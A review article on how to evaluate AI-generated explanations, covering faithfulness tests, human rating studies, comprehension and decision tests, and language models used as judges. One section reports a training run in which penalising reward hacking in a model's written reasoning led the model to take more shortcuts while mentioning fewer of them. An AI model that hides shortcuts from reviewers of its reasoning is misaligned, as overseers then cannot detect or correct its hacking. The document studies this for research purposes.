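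Yeo and colleagues automated a similar test for Llama 2 (70B), a 2023 model, using common-sense questions. GPT-4 edited each question so that a different answer became correct. If Llama answered both versions correctly but its explanation for the edited question shared no words with the edit, the researchers counted the explanation as unfaithful. This rule is lenient, because a model can repeat a word from the question without relying on it.

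The rule also favours the prompting method that Yeo and colleagues propose, which generates several explanations and picks one partly because it shares words with the question and answer. On one set of questions, this method scored more than 75% higher overall than most other methods, but some of that lead may come from rewarding shared words twice, once when choosing the explanation and again when scoring it.

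The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning. But one prompting method did well on this test and performed poorly on the questions themselves, apparently because it made the model more likely to change any answer.

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers, as Limpijankit and colleagues did. If people correctly predict 62% of a model's answers to new cases without an explanation and 70% after reading one, the explanation has improved their predictions by 8 percentage points. The cases have to be new because an explanation often gives away the answer it explains.

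When Kuo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for faithful explanations, its faithfulness score fell. They measured this score by rewording tweets and checking whether the explanations stayed consistent. Their other fidelity score, which combines how well a second model could predict GPT-3.5's answers from the explanations with how brief the explanations were, didn't change. Consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model could give the same wrong reason every time.

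### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

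According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words related to hacking 61% less often over the course of training, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop is in the use of certain words, so it doesn't mean that the model took or mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46.

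In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon.

Someone who rates only the written reasoning can't notice a shortcut left out of it. Google could find these cases because it also examined the solutions. Training a model to earn higher fidelity ratings from users might have a similar effect, since users can mark down only the faults they see, and training may hide a fault without fixing it.

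### How correctness affects understanding

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how wrong an explanation can be before people stop learning from it. They showed 200 people a series of curves and told them that an AI system sorted the curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The explanation highlighted part of the curve, and people needed it to know where to look because random bumps elsewhere looked similar.

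The researchers simulated the AI system, so they knew which stretch of each curve mattered and could shift the highlighting away from it. Each of four groups of about 50 people saw highlighting that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each one, then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

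| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% correct, in percentage points (95% interval) | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly fell when correctness dropped to 70%. The result for 85% is inconclusive, because its interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, since accuracy hardly fell further at 55%. But people in the 70% group were already close to guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further.

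Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right.

When the highlighting was less correct, people's sense of understanding fell proportionally much less than their accuracy above guessing. With fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Their accuracy fell from 19 percentage points above guessing to 2.5. The 37% who still agreed had received feedback on 20 predictions, which should have shown many of them that they didn't understand the AI.

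The participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. When the highlighting was fully correct, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Ratings may therefore be least informative when explanations are wrong, which is when researchers most need them.

A simpler explanation for the two least correct groups is that there were few real differences in understanding for ratings to correlate with. Luck alone would give accuracy a standard deviation of about 11 points over 20 guesses, and the actual figures were about 13. This doesn't explain the result at 85%, where the standard deviation was 18 points. But with 51 people, even a correlation of exactly zero has a confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.28, so the finding needs to be replicated.

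The percentages don't carry over to written explanations. A letter that makes five true statements about a refund and gives a false reason for the missing $100 is 83% correct by a simple count of claims, but it doesn't correctly explain the one thing the taxpayer asked about.

### Do people give wrong explanations lower ratings?

People sometimes notice wrong explanations. Baer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which nonsensical or less correct explanations reduced trust in an AI system, and others in which explanations increased trust even when incorrect. Whether readers notice probably depends a great deal on what they can check.

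In an older experiment, reported in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people short texts, questions about them, and answers, half of which were wrong. People could find the errors by checking the texts. According to one text, Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death, but the AI's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Most participants also saw an explanation, which always supported the answer. One group's explanations came from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to explain why each answer was correct, even if it wasn't.

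Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones (261 of 544). They rated explanations of correct answers as better and more helpful, but this doesn't show that people can judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Many may have marked down an explanation because they noticed that the answer was wrong. They might have given an equally low rating to an explanation that accurately showed how the model had gone wrong.

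People who found the explanations more helpful tended to be slightly worse at judging the answers (a correlation of −0.26), and the negative correlation was stronger for trust in the AI (−0.38). This is partly because half the answers were wrong, so someone who trusted every answer would have scored only 50%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, that person would have scored 95%, and the correlation could have been positive.

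Expertise may also affect what people notice. In 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 9 experts and 11 laypeople to compare two kinds of reply to questions about loan decisions and diabetes risk. One kind came from fixed templates and the other from a language model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). The raters could see the original explanation behind each reply, and the instructions told them to treat anything not in the supplied information as incorrect. These are the average ratings for factual correctness, from 1 to 5:

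| Replies | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Replies based on SHAP scores | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the language model's replies less accurate overall, especially when they were based on SHAP scores. The researchers had reversed an axis in the SHAP charts to make them easier to read, and the model sometimes interpreted the charts as if the axis had not been reversed. Laypeople also rated the SHAP-based replies less accurate on average, but the difference was not significant (p = .093). Overall, they rated the language model slightly more accurate, but this difference was not significant either (p = .42). The abstract's claim that laypeople rated the language model more accurate is therefore too strong. Both groups found the model's replies more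 coherent, plausible and useful.

Raters agreed very little on factual correctness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues counted only the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement on coherence was higher, at 0.47 for experts and 0.49 for laypeople. The experts' average rating of correctness is therefore a poor substitute for checking each claim. Studies that show participants a reference explanation also can't assume it will produce agreement, because these raters had the facts in view and still disagreed.

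### When comparing perceptions is enough

Researchers who study perception can reply that they only measure whether people perceive one explanation as more faithful than another, not whether it is accurate. They also control for correctness. Fahland and colleagues, for example, read GPT-4's explanations before the survey and gave everyone a correct one for comparison.

This reply works when the explanations are equally accurate and the conclusion is only about those explanations. Suppose a tax office has two letters about an unpaid debt, and a check of every claim finds no errors or omissions in either. If people rate one letter 5.4 for soundness and the other 4.9, the office can safely send the first, because it is true and easier to believe. But since the letters are equally accurate, the half-point difference must come from something else, such as wording, tone or chance. The study has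 therefore compared how convincing two true letters are.

If the explanations are not equally accurate, researchers can add each explanation's precision to the analysis as a covariate. They can then compare how faithful the models' explanations seem at the same level of precision. But if one model's explanations seem more faithful because they are more accurate, the adjustment removes a legitimate advantage. Researchers should report the difference with and without the adjustment.

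A survey can measure perceived fidelity correctly and still lead an office to choose the worse model for writing new explanatory letters. Suppose model A's letters average 5.4 for perceived fidelity but give a false reason 8% of the time, while model B's average 5.1 and give a false reason 1% of the time. If the survey uses three letters from each model, there is a 78% chance that all three of A's will be correct. The office would then probably choose A, and for every 10,000 letters it sent, about 800 people would receive a false reason, compared with 100 for B.

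To find the error rate, the office needs people to check letters against the files, which requires no survey participants. If they find no false reasons in 300 randomly chosen letters, the office can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

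## Checking perceived interpretability against understanding and decisions

An accurate letter is of little use if the taxpayer misunderstands it. Neither Fahland and colleagues nor Limonad and colleagues tested what participants had learned from the explanations, so a high interpretability score in either study means only that participants felt they understood them.

### Four outcomes to measure separately

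A reader can feel that they understand a letter, answer questions about it correctly, make a better decision because of it, and be suitably confident in that decision, but none of these guarantees the others. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations of AI, recommends measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because a gap between them can lead people to use a system too much or too little.

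For the refund that was $100 short, suppose the applicant has a receipt proving that she paid the old debt. These questions measure the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Question | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | "I understand why the refund was $100 lower than expected" (1 to 7) | A high rating, if the other answers are right |
| Correct answers | Why was the refund lower? (an old debt, a missing receipt, a change in income, or the letter doesn't say) | An old debt |
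| Better decisions | Which document should the applicant send to get the $100 back? | Proof that she paid the debt |
| Suitable confidence | How likely is it that you chose the right document? (0 to 100%) | People who answer 80% are right about 80% of the time |

The false reply about medical expenses, for example, could receive a high rating for understanding and still lead the applicant to send the wrong document.

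### Five experiments on energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations help with decisions. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments in place of human lay readers. The same models had also written the explanations.

The explanations covered a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the forecast's SHAP scores into a short text, which gave 120 explanations. The researchers used a method that had scored well in *From XAI to Stories*, where language models gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 4.29 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1's 4.66. They don't report grading the new texts, so they assume these were equally good.

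In every experiment, the judges saw the forecast and the household's data, performed a task, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| Experiment | Judgments | Task | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | Guess how large the forecast's error was, from four size bands | Household data alone; with SHAP scores, the program's usual error, or both; or with both and an explanation |
| 2 | 600 | The same | No explanation, the right explanation, or one written for another week |
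| 3 | 360 | Predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar if three inputs changed | Whether the judge saw an explanation of the original forecast |
| 4 | 330 | Guess the size of the error after studying five earlier weeks | Whether the five earlier weeks came with explanations |
| 5 | 720 | Decide whether the forecast was reliable | Normal or corrupted data, with or without an explanation |

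For experiment 1, the results table compares judges with and without an explanation. All of these judges had both the SHAP scores and the usual error.

| Experiment | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| 2, right explanation | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| 2, another week's explanation | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
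| 3 | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 5, normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 5, corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any experiment, but the estimates are imprecise. In experiment 3, the results are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a correct answer to more than double the odds.

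Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that explanations inflate confidence through the mere presence of text. The evidence is fairly weak, because the explanation significantly raised confidence only in experiment 2. In experiment 1, confidence rose from 3.33 with the household data alone to 3.92 with all the information, but most of that increase came from the SHAP scores and error figures. In experiment 2, the explanation for the correct week raised confidence (p = .002), and the effect of another week's explanation fell just short of significance (p = .051). The two effects didn't differ significantly (p = .12), but the estimated effect of the wrong week's explanation was only about 60% as large, so content may still matter.

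Experiments 1 and 2 were also a poor test of whether explanations can help. SHAP scores describe what pushed a forecast up or down but give little information about how far off it was, and the judges already had the scores. The judges would have done better by always choosing the band from 5% to 15%, which was right for 29 of the 60 weeks (48%).

The results may not be very repeatable either. The fullest condition in experiment 1 and the right-explanation condition in experiment 2 appear to have given the judges the same information, yet accuracy was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. That gap is larger than any change the explanations made to accuracy in the first four experiments.

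Experiment 5 has the most worrying result. The household normally used about 178 kWh a week. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data so that the most recent week's use was around 51 kWh in cold months and 328 kWh in warm ones, then produced new forecasts and explanations. Judges without an explanation recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable, while judges with one recognised only 15%. The interaction between corrupted data and explanations was significant (p = .002).

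The instructions for writing the explanations may be partly responsible. They called for guidance on how much a lay reader could trust the forecast, and they included error figures from normal weeks. The published example, about a normal week, ends by telling the reader that they can reasonably trust the prediction, although that forecast was 15.7% too low, which put it in the second-worst band. Similar reassurance about a corrupted week would be badly misleading. It is unknown whether people would be misled as often.

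### Higher ratings without clearly better performance

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (*Beyond Transparency*, 2025) tested explanations on 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists, who judged news articles with the help of an AI system's truthfulness rating. Of these, 133 saw no explanation, 140 saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and 133 saw a paragraph about why the article was true or false. Humans wrote these paragraphs, using material from the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate what a good model might produce.

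Both groups that received explanations rated usefulness and understandability significantly higher than the group that received none. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since Schmitt and colleagues define understandability as understanding of the explanations, and the group without explanations had none to understand.

The study is good evidence that people like explanations, but it doesn't settle whether explanations help them spot false news. Median accuracy was highest with the written paragraphs, but accuracy also varied more, and the researchers report no significance test. They write in one place that explanations generally help to increase performance and in another that explanations don't consistently improve it. The abstract mentions overconfidence, but the results include no measure of confidence. The number of participants is also uncertain, because excluding 167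 of 600 people leaves 433, not 406.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues, 2025) measured understanding much more carefully. Its preregistered trial followed a series of replication studies on recommendations for groups. In an earlier study in that series, explanations did not affect how fair or satisfying people found the recommendations.

The 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants, and which restaurant a system recommended. The system used one of three rules: the highest total rating, the most ratings above 3, or the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest. Participants received no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or the sentence and a bar chart. After six practice rounds, they completed six tasks, two of each kind:

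| Task | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the system would recommend | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Choose a change that would alter the recommendation | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Judge whether a recommendation was correct | 82% | 91% | 84% |

Explanations had no significant effect on overall accuracy (p = .23) or on how well people felt they understood the system (p = .10). The sentence group had the highest accuracy on all three tasks, so a small benefit remains possible. People without an explanation could work out much of the rule from the ratings and the practice rounds.

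The rule itself did affect understanding, but the effect differed between perceived understanding and task scores. Compared with people whose system counted ratings above 3, people whose system used the highest total felt that they understood it better, and people whose system looked at the lowest ratings scored better on the tasks. A designer with only one of these measures might have chosen a different rule from a designer with only the other.

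### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also understand everything in an explanation and still infer something it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used a program that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease, along with four kinds of explanation, none written by a language model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false.

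| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how changing two health measures would alter one person's result | 85% |
| Chart of how important each measure was overall | 68% |
| Sentence about a change that would lower a person's predicted risk | 53% |
| The program's full structure | 50% |

For the statements that the explanations didn't settle, the best result was 39%, for the sentence about lowering risk. One such statement, about the chart, was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart doesn't settle this because it shows only how much the program relies on each measure, not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

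Participants who misread the importance chart or the full structure in this way were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Participants' scores on the settled statements had no significant relationship with their scores on the others.

Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easier explanations are more misleading. On the unsettled statements, participants did not do significantly worse with the map or the chart than with the full structure, which was much harder to understand. Participants also chose "cannot infer" for an average of only 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. Some may have been reluctant to use that option, as people often are in tests.

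Readers can make similar mistakes with a letter about a refund. If the letter explains that the office deducted $100 for an unpaid debt, a taxpayer may conclude that they now owe nothing, although the letter gives no information about other debts.

### When ratings do predict performance

In the same study, ratings were a good guide to how well people understood the information the explanations did contain. Participants rated the map and the importance chart easiest to understand, and they understood those two best.

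Shymanski and colleagues' study of when to claim a pension also found that, among the 126 people who received an explanation, those who felt it had helped them understand the task tended to make smaller errors when tested (a correlation of −0.32). Satisfaction with the AI agent was almost unrelated to errors (−0.07). The strongest correlation with errors, −0.39, was for satisfaction with the practice session, which all 189 participants rated. Asking people whether an explanation helped them with something specific makes sense, because a general question about satisfaction may measure little more than whether they liked the system.

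However, ratings may not show which explanation was better, even when they show which people understood. In the pension study, empty explanations led to larger errors than real ones but did not receive significantly lower ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same team, explanations that people could act on similarly improved performance but not ratings. A tax office that relied on ratings could therefore miss a real improvement in its letters or approve a useless change. Baer and colleagues' results also suggest that ratings reflect understanding less accurately when explanations are wrong.

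### Why ratings and performance come apart

Fluent writing is one likely reason, because readers may mistake ease of reading for understanding. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that fluency helps explain why even another week's explanation seemed to raise confidence, but they can't separate its effect from that of length. Both kinds of explanation added as many as 200 words, while the comparison condition added none, and a longer text can look like stronger evidence whatever it contains.

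Sometimes the explanation contains nothing that helps with the task. A clear account of why a refund was $100 short deserves a high rating, but it won't help anyone guess when the money will arrive. Poor performance on that question would not be evidence that the explanation was unclear. Before running a study, researchers should write down which fact in the explanation participants need for each task, and drop any task that has no such fact.

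Ratings of understanding also depend on when people are asked. Waterschoot and colleagues asked people how well they understood the system before and after the six tasks, and the ratings fell. People have little chance to notice what they don't know until they try to use what they have read.

Short tests are noisy, which can also make ratings and performance seem less closely related than they are. The restaurant study used only six right-or-wrong tasks, so luck probably accounts for about 40% of the variation in its scores, by a rough calculation from the published averages. If so, people's ratings would correlate with their scores at only about 0.75 even if they knew exactly how well they understood the system.

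### Adding a test and a decision to a rating study

A tax office could add both to its survey in this order:

1. Ask about trust and background, then randomly assign each person to one of the letters or to no letter.
2. Show the refund process, the applicant's question and the letter, and keep the letter on the screen.
3. Ask for ratings of clarity, compactness and comprehensibility, and of the statement "I understand why the refund was $100 lower than expected."
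4. Ask which document the applicant should send, and how confident the person is in that choice.
5. Ask the comprehension questions, each with a confidence rating.
6. Repeat the statement about understanding.
7. Show the reference explanation and ask for the fidelity ratings.

People make the decision before answering the comprehension questions because a question about an old debt would hint at the right document. They do both before seeing the reference explanation, which contains the answers. People who receive no letter skip the letter ratings but answer everything else up to step 6. Their answers show how much people can work out or guess from the process description alone.

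Participants should be able to reread an explanation while answering questions about it, because taxpayers can reread a letter. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of recommendations, the researchers removed each explanation before asking two multiple-choice questions about it. They note that correct answers then depend on short-term memory as well as comprehension.

The comprehension questions should cover different skills. If the letter explains that the office deducted a $100 debt from a refund of $640, these would work:

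- **Applying the rule:** How much would the office have paid if the debt had been $60? ($580)
- **Spotting an error:** Another applicant was due $500, owed $200 and received $400. Was that correct? (No, it should have been $300.)
- **Recognising what is missing:** Does the applicant have any other debts? (The letter doesn't say.)

Some questions should have "the letter doesn't say" as a wrong option, so that people can't score well by always choosing it. Asking participants to explain the shortfall in their own words also helps. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern, which multiple-choice questions might not have revealed. Two people should score these answers independently. In that study, two coders agreed on 173 of 200 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

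The office should also include a case where its decision is wrong. For example, the applicant's file could show that the debt belongs to somebody else with the same name. If fewer people notice the mistake when they are given a fluent letter about the debt, the letter does the same harm as the explanations of corrupted forecasts.

### Scoring the answers

The comprehension score is the share of questions a person answers correctly, and the decision is scored as right or wrong. Researchers should also report each type of question separately, as Stumpf and colleagues recommend, because an average can hide that people can repeat the reason but can't use it.

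For confidence, the simplest score is a person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. A positive number means overconfidence. But this score can be misleading, as three invented readers show. Each answered four questions correctly and two incorrectly:

| Reader | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence minus share correct | Average squared error |
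|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | +23 points | 0.28 |
| B | 60% | 60% | −7 points | 0.23 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 0 points | 0.32 |

Reader C has a perfect score on the simple measure despite being most confident when wrong. The squared error penalizes this, and reader C's is the highest, which makes it the worst. To calculate it, researchers count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract that from the person's confidence (with 80% as 0.8), square the result, and average over all the questions.

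Researchers can analyse right and wrong answers with a logistic version of the mixed model used for the ratings. It predicts the odds of a correct answer. They will probably need more people than for the ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who choose the right document, the office would need about 150 people per group, compared with 98 to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in a rating.

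## Using models in place of human raters

Comparing models properly takes many texts and hundreds of participants, and an office that changes its prompt has to recruit people again. Language models can rate explanations much faster and more cheaply. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected almost nine million ratings from 14 models and about 10,000 from people.

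Limonad and colleagues call surveys like their own tedious and time-consuming, and they tried two replacements on the tax-refund data. One was a regression that predicted ratings from the text and the reader's background. The other was a language model that rated explanations in the role of a particular participant.

### Predicting ratings from the text

The researchers converted the words of each of the 12 explanations into numbers, then used principal component analysis to reduce how many numbers represented each explanation. They used a regression to predict ratings from these numbers and each participant's digital skills and business-process expertise. It explained 13.2% of the variation in fidelity ratings and 11.7% in interpretability ratings. Neither participant trait made a significant difference, and more flexible methods did no better than the regression.

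Part of this fit is due to chance. The adjusted figures that the researchers published for a subset of the data imply that the regression used about 14 predictors, and 14 columns of random numbers would explain about 5% of the variation in 256 ratings. After correcting for this, the regression explains roughly 8% of the variation for fidelity and 7% for interpretability.

A bigger problem is that there were only 12 texts. Eleven numbers are enough to tell 12 texts apart, so a regression can match the average rating of each one without capturing anything about what makes an explanation good. A better test is to have the regression predict the ratings of an explanation it wasn't fitted to. Limonad and colleagues report no such test, and 12 texts would be too few for a reliable one.

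### Posing as a participant

In the other method, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 received an explanation to rate, the reference explanation, and one participant's gender, education, digital skills, expertise and taxpayer status. They were prompted to give one rating for fidelity and one for interpretability, each from 1 to 7.

GPT-4o's fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.251 with participants' actual scores, and Llama's had a correlation of 0.221. For interpretability, the correlation was 0.132 for GPT-4o, and the paper gives no figure for Llama. Squaring these correlations shows that the models' scores account for 6.3%, 4.9% and 1.7% of the variation between individual ratings, respectively.

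That sounds hopeless, but predicting one person's rating is much harder than predicting the average for a text. Suppose four people rate each of three letters, and a model's scores match the averages exactly:

| Letter | Four people's ratings | Average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The model's scores correlate perfectly with the average ratings but at only 0.26 with the 12 individual ratings, because people disagree so much about the same letter. The model would still be very useful to a tax office that has to choose one letter for everyone.

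In the tax-refund study, differences between texts explained roughly 13% of the variation in fidelity ratings. A judge that gave each text its average rating would have reached a correlation of only about 0.36 (the square root of 0.13) with individual ratings, so GPT-4o's 0.251 is respectable. If GPT-4o's scores depended only on the text, they would correlate at about 0.7 with the texts' averages. But with 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to tell whether GPT-4o is a poor judge or an excellent one.

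A crude rule that gives all of Flan-UL2's explanations one score and everything else a higher one would have done better. Based on the published averages, its scores correlate at 0.32 with the individual fidelity ratings. This rule relies on hindsight, but GPT-4o's correlation could likewise come entirely from low scores for Flan-UL2. In that case, GPT-4o's scores wouldn't help an agency choose among the other three models.

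Having a model pose as a specific person probably added little, since digital skills and expertise didn't predict ratings in the regression either. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) similarly found that, in two large surveys of social attitudes and values, four models given people's demographic details never predicted individual answers better than the strongest simple statistical baseline.

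### Studies that didn't ask people

Some researchers use models as raters without comparing the models' ratings with people's. *From XAI to Stories* averaged grades from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the top-scoring explanations. Models tend to overrate text from their own family, and averaging two judges' grades halves the effect of one judge's bias. If DeepSeek-R1 gave its own explanations an extra 0.74 points and GPT-4 was neutral, that would account for DeepSeek-R1's whole 0.37-point lead over GPT-4o. But GPT-4 may have overrated GPT-4o's explanations, so the net bias could go either way. Reporting each judge's grades separately would help show its direction.

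Soyarar, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Evaluation Methodology of Explanation Strategies*, simulated the participants as well as their ratings, partly to avoid privacy rules. They generated 100 fictional film fans and used a formula to set how much each fan enjoyed each film. Three models read a fan's viewing history and rated explanations of recommendations on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers conclude that the models' evaluations are much like people's, but they report no human ratings. The models also disagreed on whether an explanation would change the fan's decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes most often, while the other two rarely or never did.

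Kuo and colleagues used models to score interpretability because human raters are expensive and subjective. But readers' subjective impressions are what a study of perceived interpretability wants to measure. Two of their three scores hardly varied across the four prompts, with fluency between 0.89 and 0.91 and readability between 0.45 and 0.47. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether readers would have seen a difference.

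### How closely models match people

Wardatzky and colleagues did make the comparison. They had a model write explanations of film recommendations from prompts with different information, and 216 people rated 100 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as transparency and satisfaction. About 17 people rated each explanation. These are the averages over all six qualities:

| Information in the prompt | People | 14 models |
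|---|---|---|
| Reader is a layperson, goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Reader is a layperson, plus viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual reason only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Like people, the models rated the last kind of explanation lowest, but the gap between best and worst was 0.98 in their ratings, nearly double the 0.51 in people's. They ordered the other four kinds differently from people, though those averages are so close that the order may mean little.

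The explanations people liked most came from a prompt that contained no information about the viewer or the recommender, so the model that wrote them had made up the viewer's tastes. The model judges also rated these explanations highly. Those ratings are a serious failure if the judges are meant to check facts, but correct if they are meant to predict what readers think. Catching errors that readers miss would make a model better at checking facts, but its ratings would then match readers' ratings less closely.

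Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to matching people's ratings of individual explanations, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.41. Ignoring ties, this means it put a random pair of explanations in the same order as people about 70% of the time. Participants agreed with each other only slightly (0.04 to 0.11, where 0 is chance), so their average ratings were noisy, and even a perfect judge couldn't have matched them closely.

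The models shared some biases with people. Both gave higher ratings to longer explanations, with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read, but this tendency was much stronger in the models. The models differed particularly from people when rating whether an explanation would help someone notice a bad recommendation. People gave this quality their highest average rating, 3.78, while the models averaged below 3 over a larger set of explanations.

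Other comparisons are more favourable to models. In *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025), a model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and better in 6 of 12 cases. However, this standard is easy to meet when people agree as little as Wardatzky and colleagues' participants did.

More capable models still differ from people in ways that could change a study's conclusions. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared human and model ratings of explanations for one of its neural networks:

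| Quality | People | Claude Opus | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.01 | 4.46 | 4.77 |
| Faithfulness | 4.03 | 4.74 | 3.94 |
| Correctness | 4.05 | 4.57 | 3.86 |

People rated the three qualities almost equally, but a researcher who relied on GPT-5.1's ratings would conclude that the explanations were much more understandable than faithful.

A model judge can also rank systems correctly but misjudge how far apart they are. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same score as a human rater for 56% of 73 claims, and a second human did so for 58%. GPT-5 also ranked the three systems that had produced the claims in the same order as the first rater, but it put the top system 1.33 points above the bottom one, compared with the rater's 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same order, with a gap of 1.54 points.

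### A test for replacing one rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test requires the same people to rate every text, and a survey that rotates texts among participants doesn't meet this requirement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed it.

One test of whether a model can replace a human rater repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so agreement must be at least 0.34. The model passes if the change stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the samples. About 100 texts are often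 enough.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, using 20 sets of human judgments. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and set (35%), or in 95 (47%) when the best prompt was used for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 sets with at least one kind of prompt. In the main analysis, no model passed on persuasion, which may be the closest of these tasks to judging explanations.

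The test suits explanation ratings less well than it seems to. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. Wardatzky and colleagues found agreement around that level, and Feustel and colleagues found even lower agreement on factual correctness. For ratings like these, researchers should compare the model's ratings with averages over many people.

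### Validating a model as a judge

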